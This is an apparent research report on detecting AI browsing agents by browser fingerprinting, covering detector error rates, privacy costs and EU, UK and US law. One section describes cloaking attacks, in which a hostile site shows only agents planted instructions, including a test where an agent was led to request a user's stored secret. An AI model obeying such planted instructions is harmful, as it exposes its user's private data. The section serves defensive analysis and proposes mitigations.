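There appear to be no published false positive rates for users of remote desktops or assistive technology, although both could easily resemble automation. A screen reader can activate a button without any pointer movement, and dictation software can insert a whole phrase without key presses. A remote desktop may run on a virtual machine and transmit only some of the pointer's positions. Detectors that rely on pointer and typing patterns therefore need to be tested on people who use these tools, not just on more students.

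Browser makers could help measure the problem. Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* describes how Firefox can record how many CAPTCHAs its users meet, which kinds they are and whether users complete them. Mozilla uses this to check that new privacy features don't lead to more CAPTCHAs. It could measure how many extra CAPTCHAs a feature causes by turning the feature on for a random half of a group of users and comparing the two halves, without anyone having to label visitors as human or automated.

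### New agents and new browser versions

New agents mostly cause missed detections. If a detector caught 70% of agents instead of 99% because many were unfamiliar, the share of correct flags in the first example would fall only from 67% to 59%. The site's operators might not notice, since an undetected agent looks like an ordinary visitor in their records.

A new browser version can cause a sudden increase in false alarms. If 3% of people installed an update that the detector mistook for a disguise, as Browser Polygraph did with Firefox 119, the site would flag about 39,000 people instead of 9,800. The share of correct flags would fall to 34%. A jump in flags right after a browser release is a reason to check the detector before blocking anyone.

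The published experiments show little about how quickly accuracy declines as agents change. Kang and colleagues tested no later versions, and Wang and colleagues kept Skyvern and Browser Use at fixed versions so that others could repeat their work. They saw little change in the commercial agents except ChatGPT Agent, which probably changed because of updates. If an agent changed every month, the detector would need new recordings of it every month, and new human visits to check whether the updated detector flagged more people.

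Agents may also change how they send clicks and key presses. Choudhary and colleagues expect their detector to miss agents that send input through the operating system instead of the browser's automation interface. Some could use the accessibility interfaces that also serve assistive technology. A site that tightened its rules to catch these agents would risk flagging disabled people as agents more often.

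### What did the Cloudflare test measure?

In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. The researchers had turned on AI Crawl Control, which lets a site block particular AI bots by name, and Block AI Bots, a single switch that blocks AI crawlers generally. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it by how it identified itself.

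This shows what a site gets from those free settings, but not what Cloudflare can detect. A vendor may recognise an agent and let it through because the site's rules don't cover it, or because the agent is shopping for a customer. Cloudflare also sells a separate product, Bot Management, which the researchers didn't test. They also didn't send people through the free controls, so the result doesn't measure false positives. A cautious setting might miss six agents out of seven because its designers wanted to avoid blocking customers.

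Gundelach and colleagues found further evidence that sites don't always block the automated browsers that are detected. They visited 2,128 leading sites on Cloudflare's network with four browser set-ups, one of which identified itself as "HeadlessChrome". Cloudflare almost certainly recognised that name, yet 63% of the sites blocked none of the four. Differences in the sites' settings and subscription plans are a more likely explanation than differences in Cloudflare's ability to detect the browsers.

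A better test of a detector would record its result for every visit, whether or not the site acted on it. Venugopalan and colleagues did this with DataDome and BotD, so they could count missed bots separately from people wrongly flagged as bots.

### How many leading sites detect bots?

In Gundelach and colleagues' study of 10,000 leading sites, 46% checked for automation, but only about 7% blocked automated Chromium with a visible window. In total, 1,554 sites blocked at least one of the four set-ups tested. The researchers attributed 82% of these cases to bot detection, either because the response carried a known vendor's marks (59%) or because the site blocked some set-ups and accepted others (23%). The remaining 18% may have been blocking the network or country instead.

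Refusals depended strongly on the hosting company.

| Network hosting the site | Sites tested | Refused at least one set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,128 | 37.0% |
| Akamai | 417 | 26.4% |
| Amazon | 1,720 | 16.3% |
| Fastly | 321 | 15.6% |
| Microsoft | 162 | 14.8% |
| Google | 531 | 5.1% |

These figures probably understate how many sites use bot detection on at least some of their pages. The researchers visited only home pages, while many sites guard their login pages more closely. They also counted only explicit refusals, so a site that quietly served different content would count as open. But all the visits came from one German data centre, and visits from a home internet address might have been refused less often. The researchers didn't have people visit the same sites for comparison, so the study can't show how often these defences turn people away.

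In its own test in June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of bot to the home pages of 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through without a block or challenge. Only 2.4% stopped all ten, according to Rijo. DataDome profits from the impression that sites are poorly protected, but the result fits Gundelach and colleagues' finding that most leading sites don't turn automated browsers away.

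### Which responses tolerate which errors?

The accuracy a detector needs depends on what the site does with flagged visits. The error rates in this table are rough judgements, not established standards.

| Response | Effect on a wrongly flagged person | Tolerable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting visits | None directly | Several percent, if the site knows the rate |
| A generous rate limit | Usually none | A few percent |
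| An extra check | A delay, or exclusion if the person can't pass | About 1%, if almost everyone can pass |
| Blocking | Loss of access | 0.1% at most, and often far less |

Mistakes matter least when a site is counting agents, because it can correct the total without knowing which flags were wrong. If *q* is the share of visits flagged, the estimated share of agents is (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). In the first example, the detector flags 2.96% of visits, so the estimate is (0.0296 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or 2%. But the correction depends heavily on the false positive rate, *f*. If *f* were actually 1.5% and the site still assumed 1%, it would estimate 2% when the true share of agents was only about 1.5%.

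Rate limits work well when agents and people behave very differently. Few people open 60 pages a minute, so a limit at that level would rarely affect someone flagged by mistake, while a limit of three pages a minute would restrict that person almost as much as a block. The site should also apply the limit to each session instead of each network address, because many people in an office or on a mobile network can share one address.

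An extra check, such as a CAPTCHA, lets wrongly flagged people continue. If 95% of the 9,800 people in the first example passed it, 490 would still be blocked, or 0.05% of all human visitors. Some agents would pass too. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest storing the result in a cookie so that people don't have to repeat the test, but this doesn't help those who delete their cookies, as many users of privacy tools do.

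Flagging only visitors who fail two automatic checks may prevent fewer errors than expected. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of people and their errors were independent, only 0.01% would fail both. But a Tor user might fail one check because of a shared network address and the other because of an altered time zone. When the same people fail both checks, the combined error rate stays close to 1%.

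Blocking requires the strongest evidence, although the right threshold also depends on how much harm an unwanted visit does. In the first example, the site blocks about two agents for every person, which is worthwhile only if letting in an agent does more than half as much harm as turning away a person. When agents make up only 0.5% of visits, the site blocks two people for every agent, so letting in an agent would have to do more than twice as much harm as turning away a person. A bank might accept that ratio for a money transfer, but a shop would have little reason to accept it for a product page.

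## What does this fingerprinting cost ordinary users in privacy?

A website that checks for AI agents has to fingerprint people too, because it can't tell which visitors are agents until it has collected their fingerprints. If agents make 2% of a million visits, the site collects details of people's screens, fonts and processors 980,000 times to find 20,000 agent visits. The site can also use those details to tell one person's device from another's.

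An agent's fingerprint may still describe a person's computer. Wang and colleagues found that the number of fingerprints from each local agent closely tracked the number of computers they tested it on. Cloud agents give their users more privacy from websites, because the fingerprint describes the provider's server instead of the user's laptop. But the provider can see much of what the user does.

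### How many people have a unique fingerprint?

In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Eckersley measured the browsers of visitors to a test site called Panopticlick and found that most had a fingerprint no other browser in the sample shared. In 2016, Laperdrix, Rudametkin and Baudry found an even higher share of unique fingerprints on a similar site, AmIUnique. In *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry collected fingerprints from the weather and politics pages of a popular French website, and only about a third were unique.

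| Study | Data collected | Fingerprints | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley | January to February 2010 | 470,161 | 83.6% |
| Laperdrix and colleagues | November 2014 to February 2015 | 118,934 | 89.4% |
| Gómez-Boix and colleagues | December 2016 to June 2017 | 2,067,942 | 33.6% |

Sample size explains part of the difference, because a fingerprint is more likely to have a match in a larger sample. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues drew random samples the same size as the 2016 study's, 56% of personal computers and 29% of mobile devices had unique fingerprints. Those shares are higher than in the full data but still well below the 2016 figure.

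The French visitors also had more in common with each other. About 98% reported the same time zone, so that attribute carried 0.16 bits of information, compared with 3.34 bits on AmIUnique. People who visit a site about fingerprinting may also have less typical computers. Nearly 17% of the personal computers in AmIUnique's data ran Linux, compared with 0.9% in the French data.

Browser makers were also dropping support for plugins (add-on programs such as Flash). The list of installed plugins carried 15.4 bits in Eckersley's data but 9.5 bits in the French data. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues simulated identical plugin lists on all personal computers, the share with unique fingerprints fell from 35.7% to 16.5%.

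The French figure is therefore a better guide to a large national website than to the web as a whole. It also understates the privacy risk. Only about 8% of personal computers shared a fingerprint with a group of more than 50, compared with 59% of mobile devices, and a small group gives little protection if the site also sees a network address. Eckersley estimated that 15 to 20 bits of identifying information would almost always identify one browser if the site also knew its IP address, or even just which network it was on.

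Shared fingerprints also easily became unique. Gómez-Boix and colleagues took fingerprints from groups of more than 50 identical fingerprints and changed one attribute, such as the preferred languages, to another realistic value. On personal computers, more than 85% of the altered fingerprints were unique.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 1,095 fingerprints from volunteers for *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*. The paper calls 1,091 of them unique, but elsewhere gives 1,091 as the number of different fingerprints. The reported entropy implies that 1,087 or 1,088 were unique, which is still over 99%. A sample this small doesn't show how many would remain unique among millions of people.

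### Can a site recognise the same browser later?

A tracker needs a fingerprint that is both rare and recognisable on the next visit. According to *SoK*, 80% of browser fingerprints change within 10 days. But a site can often link the new fingerprint to the old one. Eckersley wrote a simple algorithm to do this for returning visitors, and 99.1% of its guesses were correct.

Extra detail can make a fingerprint rarer but less stable. Santos-Grueiro also tested WebGPU, a newer browser feature that lets a page run programs on the graphics chip. The programs' results, combined with their running times, differed for every volunteer. But only 57 of the 80 browsers that returned produced the same result each time, so some of the apparent uniqueness was probably noise.

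Commercial services can tolerate such changes. For *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting*, Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2026) bought access to Fingerprint Pro. This paid service is based on FingerprintJS, the open-source library that Wang and colleagues used on agents. They visited their own website with a realistic made-up fingerprint, then deleted the cookies, changed one attribute and visited again.

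The open-source library combines the attributes into one hash, so almost any change produces a new identifier. Fingerprint Pro kept the same identifier after 13 of the 26 changes, including changes to the screen resolution, the fonts and the picture the browser drew. That rose to 19 of the 26 when the second visit also used private browsing. The service's cookies last for a year, and when the researchers left them in place, the service recognised the browser even after they changed the declared browser, operating system and IP address together.

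The second visit always came immediately after the first, so the experiment doesn't show how well Fingerprint Pro follows people over weeks. The service also gave some different visitors the same identifier. Of 1,000 made-up Mac fingerprints, only 66.7% received a unique identifier. The service seems to trade some confusion between visitors for losing track of fewer of them.

### Do companies use fingerprints for tracking?

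A fingerprinting script on a website may be there to stop fraud, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone is tracking the site's visitors. *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* notes that earlier studies had counted scripts without establishing their purpose. To show tracking, researchers need to connect the fingerprint to something a company does with it, such as choosing an advertisement.

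The study looked for that connection and concluded that fingerprinting is widespread in online advertising. Texas A&M Engineering's *Websites are tracking you via browser fingerprinting* adds that people who opt out of tracking under European or Californian privacy law may still be tracked this way. This is stronger evidence of tracking than a count of scripts, but it doesn't show that companies that collect fingerprints for security also use them for advertising.

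Google had banned fingerprinting in its advertising products since at least 2019 but dropped the ban in early 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief Digital Fingerprinting* (2026).

Security companies may collect more than advertisers do. Luo and colleagues found that six of eight popular fingerprinting services sent browser attributes to their own servers instead of only a hash, including all five that the researchers classed as security services. InsurAds, which measures attention to advertisements, sent only an identifier calculated in the browser.

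| Service | Attributes sent in each fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Akamai | 132 |
| Fingerprint Pro | 122 |
| Sift Science | 72 |
| Human Security | 65 |

Websites can have a legitimate reason to send attributes unhashed, because a server can't check whether a screen size fits an iPhone if it receives only a single hash of the screen size and device model. But unhashed attributes also let a service match a visitor whose fingerprint has changed slightly, so no one can tell from the data alone whether a company is looking for bots or tracking people. The company Fingerprint sells its service for both purposes.

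### How much information does each task need?

Telling ten equally common runtimes apart takes about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), while singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33. But a tracker usually knows something about the person already. If it knows that they live in a town of 50,000, it needs only 15.6 more bits. In 2009, the digital rights group EFF found that browsers' User-Agent strings alone conveyed about 10.5 bits on average.

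A site that wants to know only which agent is visiting, if any, needs even less information. Suppose people make 98% of visits and ten agents make 0.2% each. The entropy of the answer is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 10 × 0.002 log₂ 0.002, or about 0.21 bits. For a person, the answer "not an agent" reveals only 0.03 bits. Most of the privacy loss therefore comes from the evidence the site collects to reach the answer.

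Some evidence is much more economical than other evidence. If *X* is an attribute and *S* is the software behind the visit, the attribute's entropy has two parts:

*H*(*X*) = *I*(*X*; *S*) + *H*(*X* | *S*)

The first part, *I*(*X*; *S*), is how much the attribute reveals about the software. The second, *H*(*X* | *S*), is the variation that remains among visits from the same software, which a tracker can use to tell users apart. In Wang and colleagues' data, Claude for Chrome had two equally common fingerprints that depended on the laptop, so it had one bit of this remaining variation. An ideal attribute would differ between products but be the same for all users of the same product.

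The usual attributes fall well short of this. Santos-Grueiro added them in stages and measured how many of the 1,095 volunteers' records became unique.

| Attributes | Entropy (bits) | Unique records |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and operating system | 2.96 | 0% |
| Also their versions | 4.28 | 2.9% |
| Also screen, time zone and hardware | 9.66 | 72.1% |
| Also fonts and graphics tests | 9.95 | 90.0% |

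The first two rows contain roughly enough information to tell a few kinds of software apart, and they expose few people. The largest increase comes from the screen, time zone and hardware. These attributes also helped identify ChatGPT Agent, which had an unusual screen size and 13 processor cores. The core count was one of only two attributes that gave a visitor a new Fingerprint Pro identifier in private mode without triggering a warning. It can therefore help a site recognise a cloud agent and tell people apart.

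A sample of 1,095 can show at most 10.1 bits of entropy, and the earlier rows already account for most of that. The small increase in the last row therefore doesn't mean that fonts and graphics are harmless.

Identifying a visitor's software can also help identify the visitor if few people use that software. If one visitor in 1,000 uses a particular agent, recognising it provides about 10 bits of identifying information about that user. It would provide much less if half of all visitors used the same agent.

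### What do typing and browsing reveal?

To detect agents that run in a person's ordinary browser, a site also has to record what people do on the page. The script that Lugoloobi and colleagues used on agents logged the position of each click, the direction and distance of scrolling, key presses and the time between them, with times recorded to the millisecond. It would collect the same kind of data from a person.

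A script that listens for key presses can record which keys someone pressed as well as when, so it could capture a sentence that a visitor typed and deleted before sending the form. Most typing clues that distinguish agents need only the timing and type of each event, so a carefully designed script would discard the letters immediately. Timing can be sensitive too, since it may reveal that someone has a tremor or uses a screen reader.

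Browsing habits can reveal even more if a company sees a visitor on several sites. Suppose a local newspaper's site, a chess site and a bank's site each get regular visits from one person in 100. If the three habits were independent, only one person in a million would have all three, which amounts to about 20 bits of identifying information. Real habits overlap, so three sites would usually provide less, but a few more sites could make up the difference. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2023) found that the websites people habitually visit can identify them even when a company has limited data about their browsing.

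Recognising people by their habits weakens the protection they get from ordinary changes to their devices and connections. Crichton, Cranor and Christin explain in *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (2025) that cookies disappear, IP addresses pass to other users and browser attributes change. Many privacy tools rely on these changes to stop long-term tracking. A person's habits can stay the same throughout, so a company might recognise the person without recognising the browser.

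A security company whose script runs on thousands of sites could combine a person's visits across them, while a single shop sees only what happens on its own pages. Visitors can't easily tell whether the company does this, so their privacy depends on its own rules and on the law.

### Do privacy tools protect people?

A detector may wrongly flag people who use privacy tools as bots, while a tracking service can still recognise them. Luo and colleagues tested whether common privacy tools prevented Fingerprint Pro from recognising a browser that had no cookies from an earlier visit. They then repeated the test with a VPN, which hides the user's IP address.

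| Tool | Recognised without a VPN | Recognised with a VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's strict tracking protection | Yes | No |
| Firefox's optional resistFingerprinting setting | No | No |
| Brave | Yes | No |
| Tor Browser | No | No |
| Extensions that alter only canvas drawings | Yes | No |
| Extensions that alter only fonts, audio or WebGL | Yes | Yes |

Tor Browser hides the IP address through its own network, so it needs no separate VPN. All the tools defeated the open-source FingerprintJS, which shows that testing against a simple fingerprint can be misleading. Brave also triggered a signal that revealed its privacy settings to the website. Luo and colleagues suspect that the service adjusts its matching when it detects Brave, though they couldn't see the algorithm.

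Tor Browser was among the few tools that kept its user from being recognised, but in experiments by Venugopalan and colleagues, DataDome and the researchers' own consistency rules both flagged every request from it. A person may therefore have to choose between a browser that protects their privacy and one that websites accept.

Eckersley pointed out that a privacy tool can make its users easier to single out if too few people use it, because the tool is then a rare trait. If one visitor in four used it, detecting it would provide only 2 bits of identifying information. A privacy setting that a major browser turned on for everyone would avoid much of this problem.

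### What if a hostile site recognises an agent?

Recognition can also be a security risk for people who use agents. A malicious website can show ordinary visitors a harmless page and show agents a different one containing instructions meant to mislead them. This is a form of cloaking, which means giving different visitors different content. A user who checks the page themselves would see only the harmless version.

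Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested this with Cursor, an AI programming tool. The test website showed people technical documentation but showed the agent a request for a secret stored on the user's machine. The attack succeeded with all three language models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test was small, and all three models have since had successors, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents would fall for such a page. It does show why an attacker would want to recognise agents, since a trap hidden from people is harder to discover.

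Willison described an attack page that appeared only to Anthropic's fetcher, using the fetcher's declared name alone to identify it. A fingerprint would let an attacker do the same to agents that don't give their names. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that an attacker who also knows which model is visiting can choose techniques known to work on it.

The possible harm depends partly on where the agent runs. An agent running as a browser extension may have access to its user's signed-in accounts, while one in a fresh cloud browser may have access to none. But a cloud agent often has a more distinctive fingerprint, so a hostile site can recognise it more reliably.

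Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with people. This could help against a hostile site, but it would make honest agents harder for other sites to recognise. Careless changes can also produce contradictions in the fingerprint that give the agent away. A more dependable defence is to limit what a misled agent can do. For example, the part that reads web pages can run without access to private data and pass only structured results to the part that plans. Security companies can also visit suspicious sites with software that looks like an agent and compare what it receives with what a person sees.

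### How could a site collect less?

The simplest safeguard is to collect coarse features that many people share, as Browser Polygraph did. That method wouldn't detect an agent running in ordinary Chrome, though, so a site would need other evidence.

A site could also process more of the data on the visitor's device. To detect ChatGPT Agent, a script could check whether the screen is 1280 × 960 pixels and the processor has 13 cores, then send back only "yes" or "no". Nearly every person's browser would send the same "no", and the site would never receive their screen size or core count. A script could also calculate how regular someone's typing was and send only the result.

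This design is weak because anyone can read the script and learn which values to change, and because a bot can send a false answer. Bots can already falsify screen sizes and core counts, but a server that receives many attributes has more chances to detect a contradiction. Checks on the device are therefore better for counting agents, most of which have no reason to cheat, than for stopping thieves. They also can't recognise an agent whose values nobody has recorded yet.

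A site can protect visitors' privacy by deleting their attributes soon after it classifies the visit. It may need the attributes for a few seconds to do this, but it can store the result without them. It can train its classifier on agents it runs itself and on volunteers. Luo and colleagues attribute much of the power of commercial services to their large stores of past fingerprints, so deleting the attributes has a real effect.

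Hashing alone is a weaker safeguard, because the same fingerprint always gives the same hash, which can serve as an identifier. A site can prevent this by mixing in a random value, called a salt, before hashing. EFF did so with IP addresses in its 2009 study and then threw the salt away. A site that changed its salt every day could count repeat visits within a day but could not use the hashes to link visits on different days.

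A different salt for each website would also stop a security company from matching hashes across its customers' sites, but the company could then no longer warn one bank that a device had just attacked another. It could still share information that is less personal, such as the fingerprint of a new agent product.

### Does security justify the collection?

Fingerprinting for security can benefit the person whose fingerprint a site collects. For example, it can help a bank notice when a thief tries to enter that person's account with a stolen password. But this benefit justifies only the collection that helps stop the thief. It doesn't justify collecting every available attribute on every page or keeping the data for other uses.

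Browser Polygraph shows that a security check can be useful with very little data. Kalantari and colleagues collected one kilobyte per visitor, while AmIUnique's browser extension gathered about 60 kilobytes. Browser Polygraph missed most account takeovers, so a bank could argue for collecting more detail, though a longer fingerprint might not stop the thieves who buy a copy of the victim's fingerprint with the password.

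Sites have less reason to collect hardware details when they are looking for AI agents. A local agent's hardware details mostly describe its owner's computer, so they can't distinguish the agent from a person using the same browser on that computer. Cloud agents are easier to recognise from these details, but a few yes-or-no checks may be enough to identify the known ones.

The agent experiments also don't show that their long lists of attributes are necessary. Their human samples, of at most 56 people each, are too small to measure how identifiable the same attributes would make the public. A company that wants to justify a full fingerprint should test it against a smaller set of attributes on the same traffic, then report how many more harmful visits the full version stops and how many more people it gives a unique fingerprint.

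The loss of privacy is easier to justify on some pages than on others. A bank has a good case for a brief, coarse check when someone signs in or sends money, and for asking for more evidence if that check finds a problem. A news site that wants to count agents has a much weaker case for taking a detailed fingerprint of every reader, especially if an outside company keeps the fingerprints and can match them with visits to other sites.

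## When may a website fingerprint visitors without asking them?

In the European Union, a website generally needs a visitor's consent before it reads information from their device, unless it needs that information to provide a service the visitor requested. The UK has a similar rule with more exceptions. Most US state privacy laws let a site collect a fingerprint by default, although visitors have sued over the practice under wiretapping laws.

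### The European rule

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which the EU adopted in 2002 and tightened in 2009, is best known as the cookie rule. It covers storing information on a user's "terminal equipment", such as a phone or laptop, and accessing information already there. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators, confirmed in *Opinion 9/2014 on the application of Directive 2002/58/EC to device fingerprinting* (2014) that the rule also applies to fingerprinting. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced the Working Party.

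Access does not require consent in two cases: when its sole purpose is to transmit a communication, and when it is "strictly necessary" to provide an online service the user explicitly requested.

The rule applies even to information that isn't personal, such as a list of fonts that millions of people have. It also protects companies and rented equipment, so it may cover an agent's cloud browser. Whether it does rarely matters, because the site's script usually runs on people's devices too.

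### Which signals count as access?

The EDPB's *Directrices 2/2023 relativas al ámbito de aplicación técnico del artículo 5* (2024), the Spanish edition of its final guidelines, explains what counts as access. The table shows how this reasoning applies to the signals agent detectors use.

| Signal | Does Article 5(3) apply? |
|---|---|
| Fonts, screen size or core count that a script reads and sends | Yes |
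| The result of a drawing or timing test | Yes, if the script sends it |
| Key presses and pointer movements | Yes, if the script sends them |
| User-Agent string and other headers | It can, if the site uses them for fingerprinting |
| IP address | Yes, if it comes from the user's own equipment |
| TLS and HTTP/2 settings | Unclear, but the argument about headers could extend to them |

Scripts are the clearest case because the site instructs the browser to send the information, whereas browsers send headers to every site without being told to. The EDPB argues that this difference isn't decisive, because one party can give the instruction and another can receive the data. The 2023 draft of its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* referred to the "abuse" of headers. The final version refers only to using them to collect information, which is an easier standard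 to meet.

Critics reply that a server doesn't gain access to a device just by receiving what the browser sends anyway. LexisNexis' *EDPB’s final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) ‘cookie rule’ Guidelines* (2024), a legal commentary, calls the EDPB's approach extremely expansive. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the dispute remains open. A site operator whose detector uses only connection data can therefore reasonably argue that the rule doesn't apply. Adding a script removes that argument, because the Working Party's opinion requires consent or an exemption even if only some parts of a fingerprint involve access.

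The EDPB accepts that there is no access while information stays on the visitor's device, but it counts sending anything derived from that information as access. A script that checks for ChatGPT Agent's screen size and core count, then sends only "yes" or "no", therefore still needs consent or an exemption.

### Which security checks are exempt?

The Working Party exempts fingerprinting that protects a service the user has requested, such as a check for repeated failed logins, but the site can't use the data for anything else. The exemption doesn't cover the security of websites or outside services that the user hasn't requested.

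A bank that fingerprints visitors to detect logins with stolen passwords therefore has a strong claim to the exemption. A publisher that wants to stop AI companies from copying its articles has a weaker one, because its readers asked for an article and gain little from the check. The publisher could argue that bots overload its servers and that it can't deliver the article without stopping them. That argument better justifies fingerprinting during an attack than fingerprinting every reader all year.

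Sites can also object that asking for consent defeats the purpose of fingerprinting for security, since a thief would refuse. This is a good reason for lawmakers to create a security exemption, but it doesn't widen the existing exemption. The EDPB deliberately left the exemptions to case-by-case assessment under national law and guidance, so whether a site needs consent may differ between member states.

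A site needs consent to fingerprint visitors even if it only wants to count agents. The Working Party concluded that using fingerprints for a site's own visitor statistics requires consent, though it thought lawmakers should create an exemption for low-risk statistics.

### When is a fingerprint personal data?

Article 5(3) governs reading the device. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to what the site does with the resulting fingerprint if the fingerprint is personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A fingerprint can be personal data even if the site doesn't know the person's name. The Working Party treats a unique identifier as personal data if a company uses it to single someone out. A header value that many people share usually presents little risk by itself.

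A coarse fingerprint can still be personal data if the site links it to an account. For example, Browser Polygraph's fingerprints were almost never unique, but they came from logged-in sessions. If the company stored a fingerprint in a customer's record, the fingerprint would be information about that customer.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data. Companies that use data for security often rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights and interests don't outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of such interests. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that keeping a website running could justify storing visitors' IP addresses after they left.

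A long fingerprint is most likely to fail at the second step. If a company can catch nearly as many thieves with 28 coarse features as with 400 detailed ones, it will struggle to show that it needs all 400.

A site that passes all three steps of the legitimate interest test still needs visitors' consent under Article 5(3) before its script reads their devices, unless an exemption applies.

### What would the Digital Omnibus change?

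The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission wanted to move the cookie rule into the GDPR, but the Council would keep it in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. Consent would remain the default, with new exemptions for a site's own anonymous visitor statistics and for the technical security of the service or the device. The statistics exemption would probably let a site count agents without asking for consent.

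The second exemption could matter more, because protecting "the service" might include protecting the website itself. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White mentions only the security of the user's device, and an exemption limited to that would do little to help a publisher keep agents out. Cornelißen's account is more detailed, but the final wording will depend on negotiations.

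The Council also rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. Instead, the Council would treat pseudonymised data as non-personal for an outside company that can't identify the people concerned. A company that processes data on a website's behalf, as a bot-detection vendor may, couldn't use this provision.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and member states would have 24 months after the law took effect to apply the new cookie rule. Some visitors might therefore not see any difference until 2029 or later.

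### The UK since February 2026

The UK's version of the cookie rule is in the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed it with effect from 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *New exceptions for non-intrusive cookies*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, announced guidance on the new rules, including how they apply to device fingerprinting, in *Final storage and access technologies guidance published* (2026).

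The Act's examples of "strictly necessary" purposes include preventing or detecting fraud and authenticating users, as Mondaq's *ICO sets the record straight on storage and access technologies* explains. This gives UK sites a firmer basis for fraud checks than a regulator's opinion from 2014. But the ICO's *What are the exceptions?* interprets the exception narrowly, applying it only if the site could not technically provide the requested service without the access. This test fits the fraud example poorly, because a shop can technically take an order without checking for fraud. The example probably means that a fraud check can qualify, but it probably doesn't settle how much data the check may collect.

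A new exception covers statistics that help a site improve its service. The site must explain what it is doing and offer an easy way to object. It may count page visits, device types and browser versions, so it could probably count agents too. It must combine the results and can't use them to make decisions about individual visitors. To block a visitor based on a fingerprint, the site needs another exception or consent.

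The maximum fine is now £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, according to ZwillGen's *ICO Cookie Crackdown 2.0*.

### State privacy laws and wiretapping suits in the US

No general federal law in the US requires consent before a site reads information from a visitor's device. Around twenty states have broad privacy laws, and most let people opt out of the sale of their data or its use for targeted advertising. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers "probabilistic identifiers" that can identify a person or device, a description that fits a browser fingerprint. It also treats typing rhythms as biometric information if they contain identifying information. Businesses may use personal information for security where reasonably necessary and proportionate.

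Wiretapping laws can be a greater risk because some require consent in advance and let individuals sue. California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Plaintiffs argue that a vendor whose script records their visit is listening in on their communication with the website. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a case about recording a visitor filling in an insurance form, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that consent had to come before the recording.

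Judges disagree about the vendor's role. Some compare a vendor that works only for the website to a tape recorder the website uses itself. Others ask whether the vendor could use the recording for its own purposes, as a security company might by training its detector on customers' traffic.

Other suits rely on California's restrictions on pen registers, which were originally devices that logged the numbers someone dialled. In *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), a federal judge let a claim proceed, reasoning that fingerprinting software could be a pen register. Other judges in California have rejected similar claims about ordinary website tracking.

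Federal courts may also dismiss a case because the plaintiff suffered no concrete harm. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), which concerned software that recorded clicks and mouse movements on a pet-supply site. State courts don't have to apply the same test, so the ruling doesn't make such recording lawful.

### A one-off check at login

The easiest of the three cases to justify is a bank running a short script when a customer signs in, checking for signs of a stolen password and then deleting the readings. The EU's existing security exemption probably covers this, the UK lists fraud detection as an example of an exempt use, and US state privacy laws generally allow it.

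The EU's Working Party does require consent if the bank stores the fingerprint and uses it to confirm that the customer is on a familiar device. It says this second use isn't strictly necessary and suggests alternatives such as one-time passwords. The distinction is awkward because both checks can use the same readings to prevent the same theft.

A website may also lose the exemption if it uses an outside company's tool. In 2023, France's regulator, CNIL, fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000, partly for using Google's reCAPTCHA at registration and login without consent. reCAPTCHA collected hardware and software details and sent them to Google for analysis.

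Even if a bank can justify fingerprinting visitors to stop thieves, that doesn't automatically justify doing it to stop agents. If a customer asks an agent to sign in for her, a check that blocks the agent doesn't help provide the service she requested. The bank would have to show that agents endanger her account, for example because a hostile page could mislead them.

### Continuous recording of typing and pointer movement

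Recording a whole visit is much harder to justify. In the EU, the site would have to show that it needs the recording for a service the visitor requested, which is difficult on a product page. In the UK, the ICO requires consent for recordings of individual visitors' actions unless the site makes them for security. Even then, the recording must be strictly necessary, so a site has a better case for recording activity on a payment page than across a whole shop.

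This rule conflicts with how the detectors work, because behaviour becomes more informative as a visit goes on. A site that recorded behaviour only on the payment page might not have enough evidence to recognise an agent.

The purpose also matters under the GDPR, which gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone. Checking whether a visitor's typing matches the account holder's usual rhythm probably counts as identification and would normally require explicit consent, but a site that only checks whether the rhythm looks human isn't identifying anyone.

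In the US, recording visitors' keystrokes is the kind of fingerprinting most likely to lead to a wiretapping suit, especially if an outside vendor receives what they type. A script that discards the letters and keeps only the timing would give plaintiffs weaker grounds to sue, though they could still bring a pen-register claim.

### Reusing the data for advertising

European and UK regulators agree that a site needs consent to use fingerprints for targeted advertising, and that a site loses the exemption that let it collect security data if it reuses the data this way. Asking for consent later doesn't fix this, because the site would already have read the device without permission.

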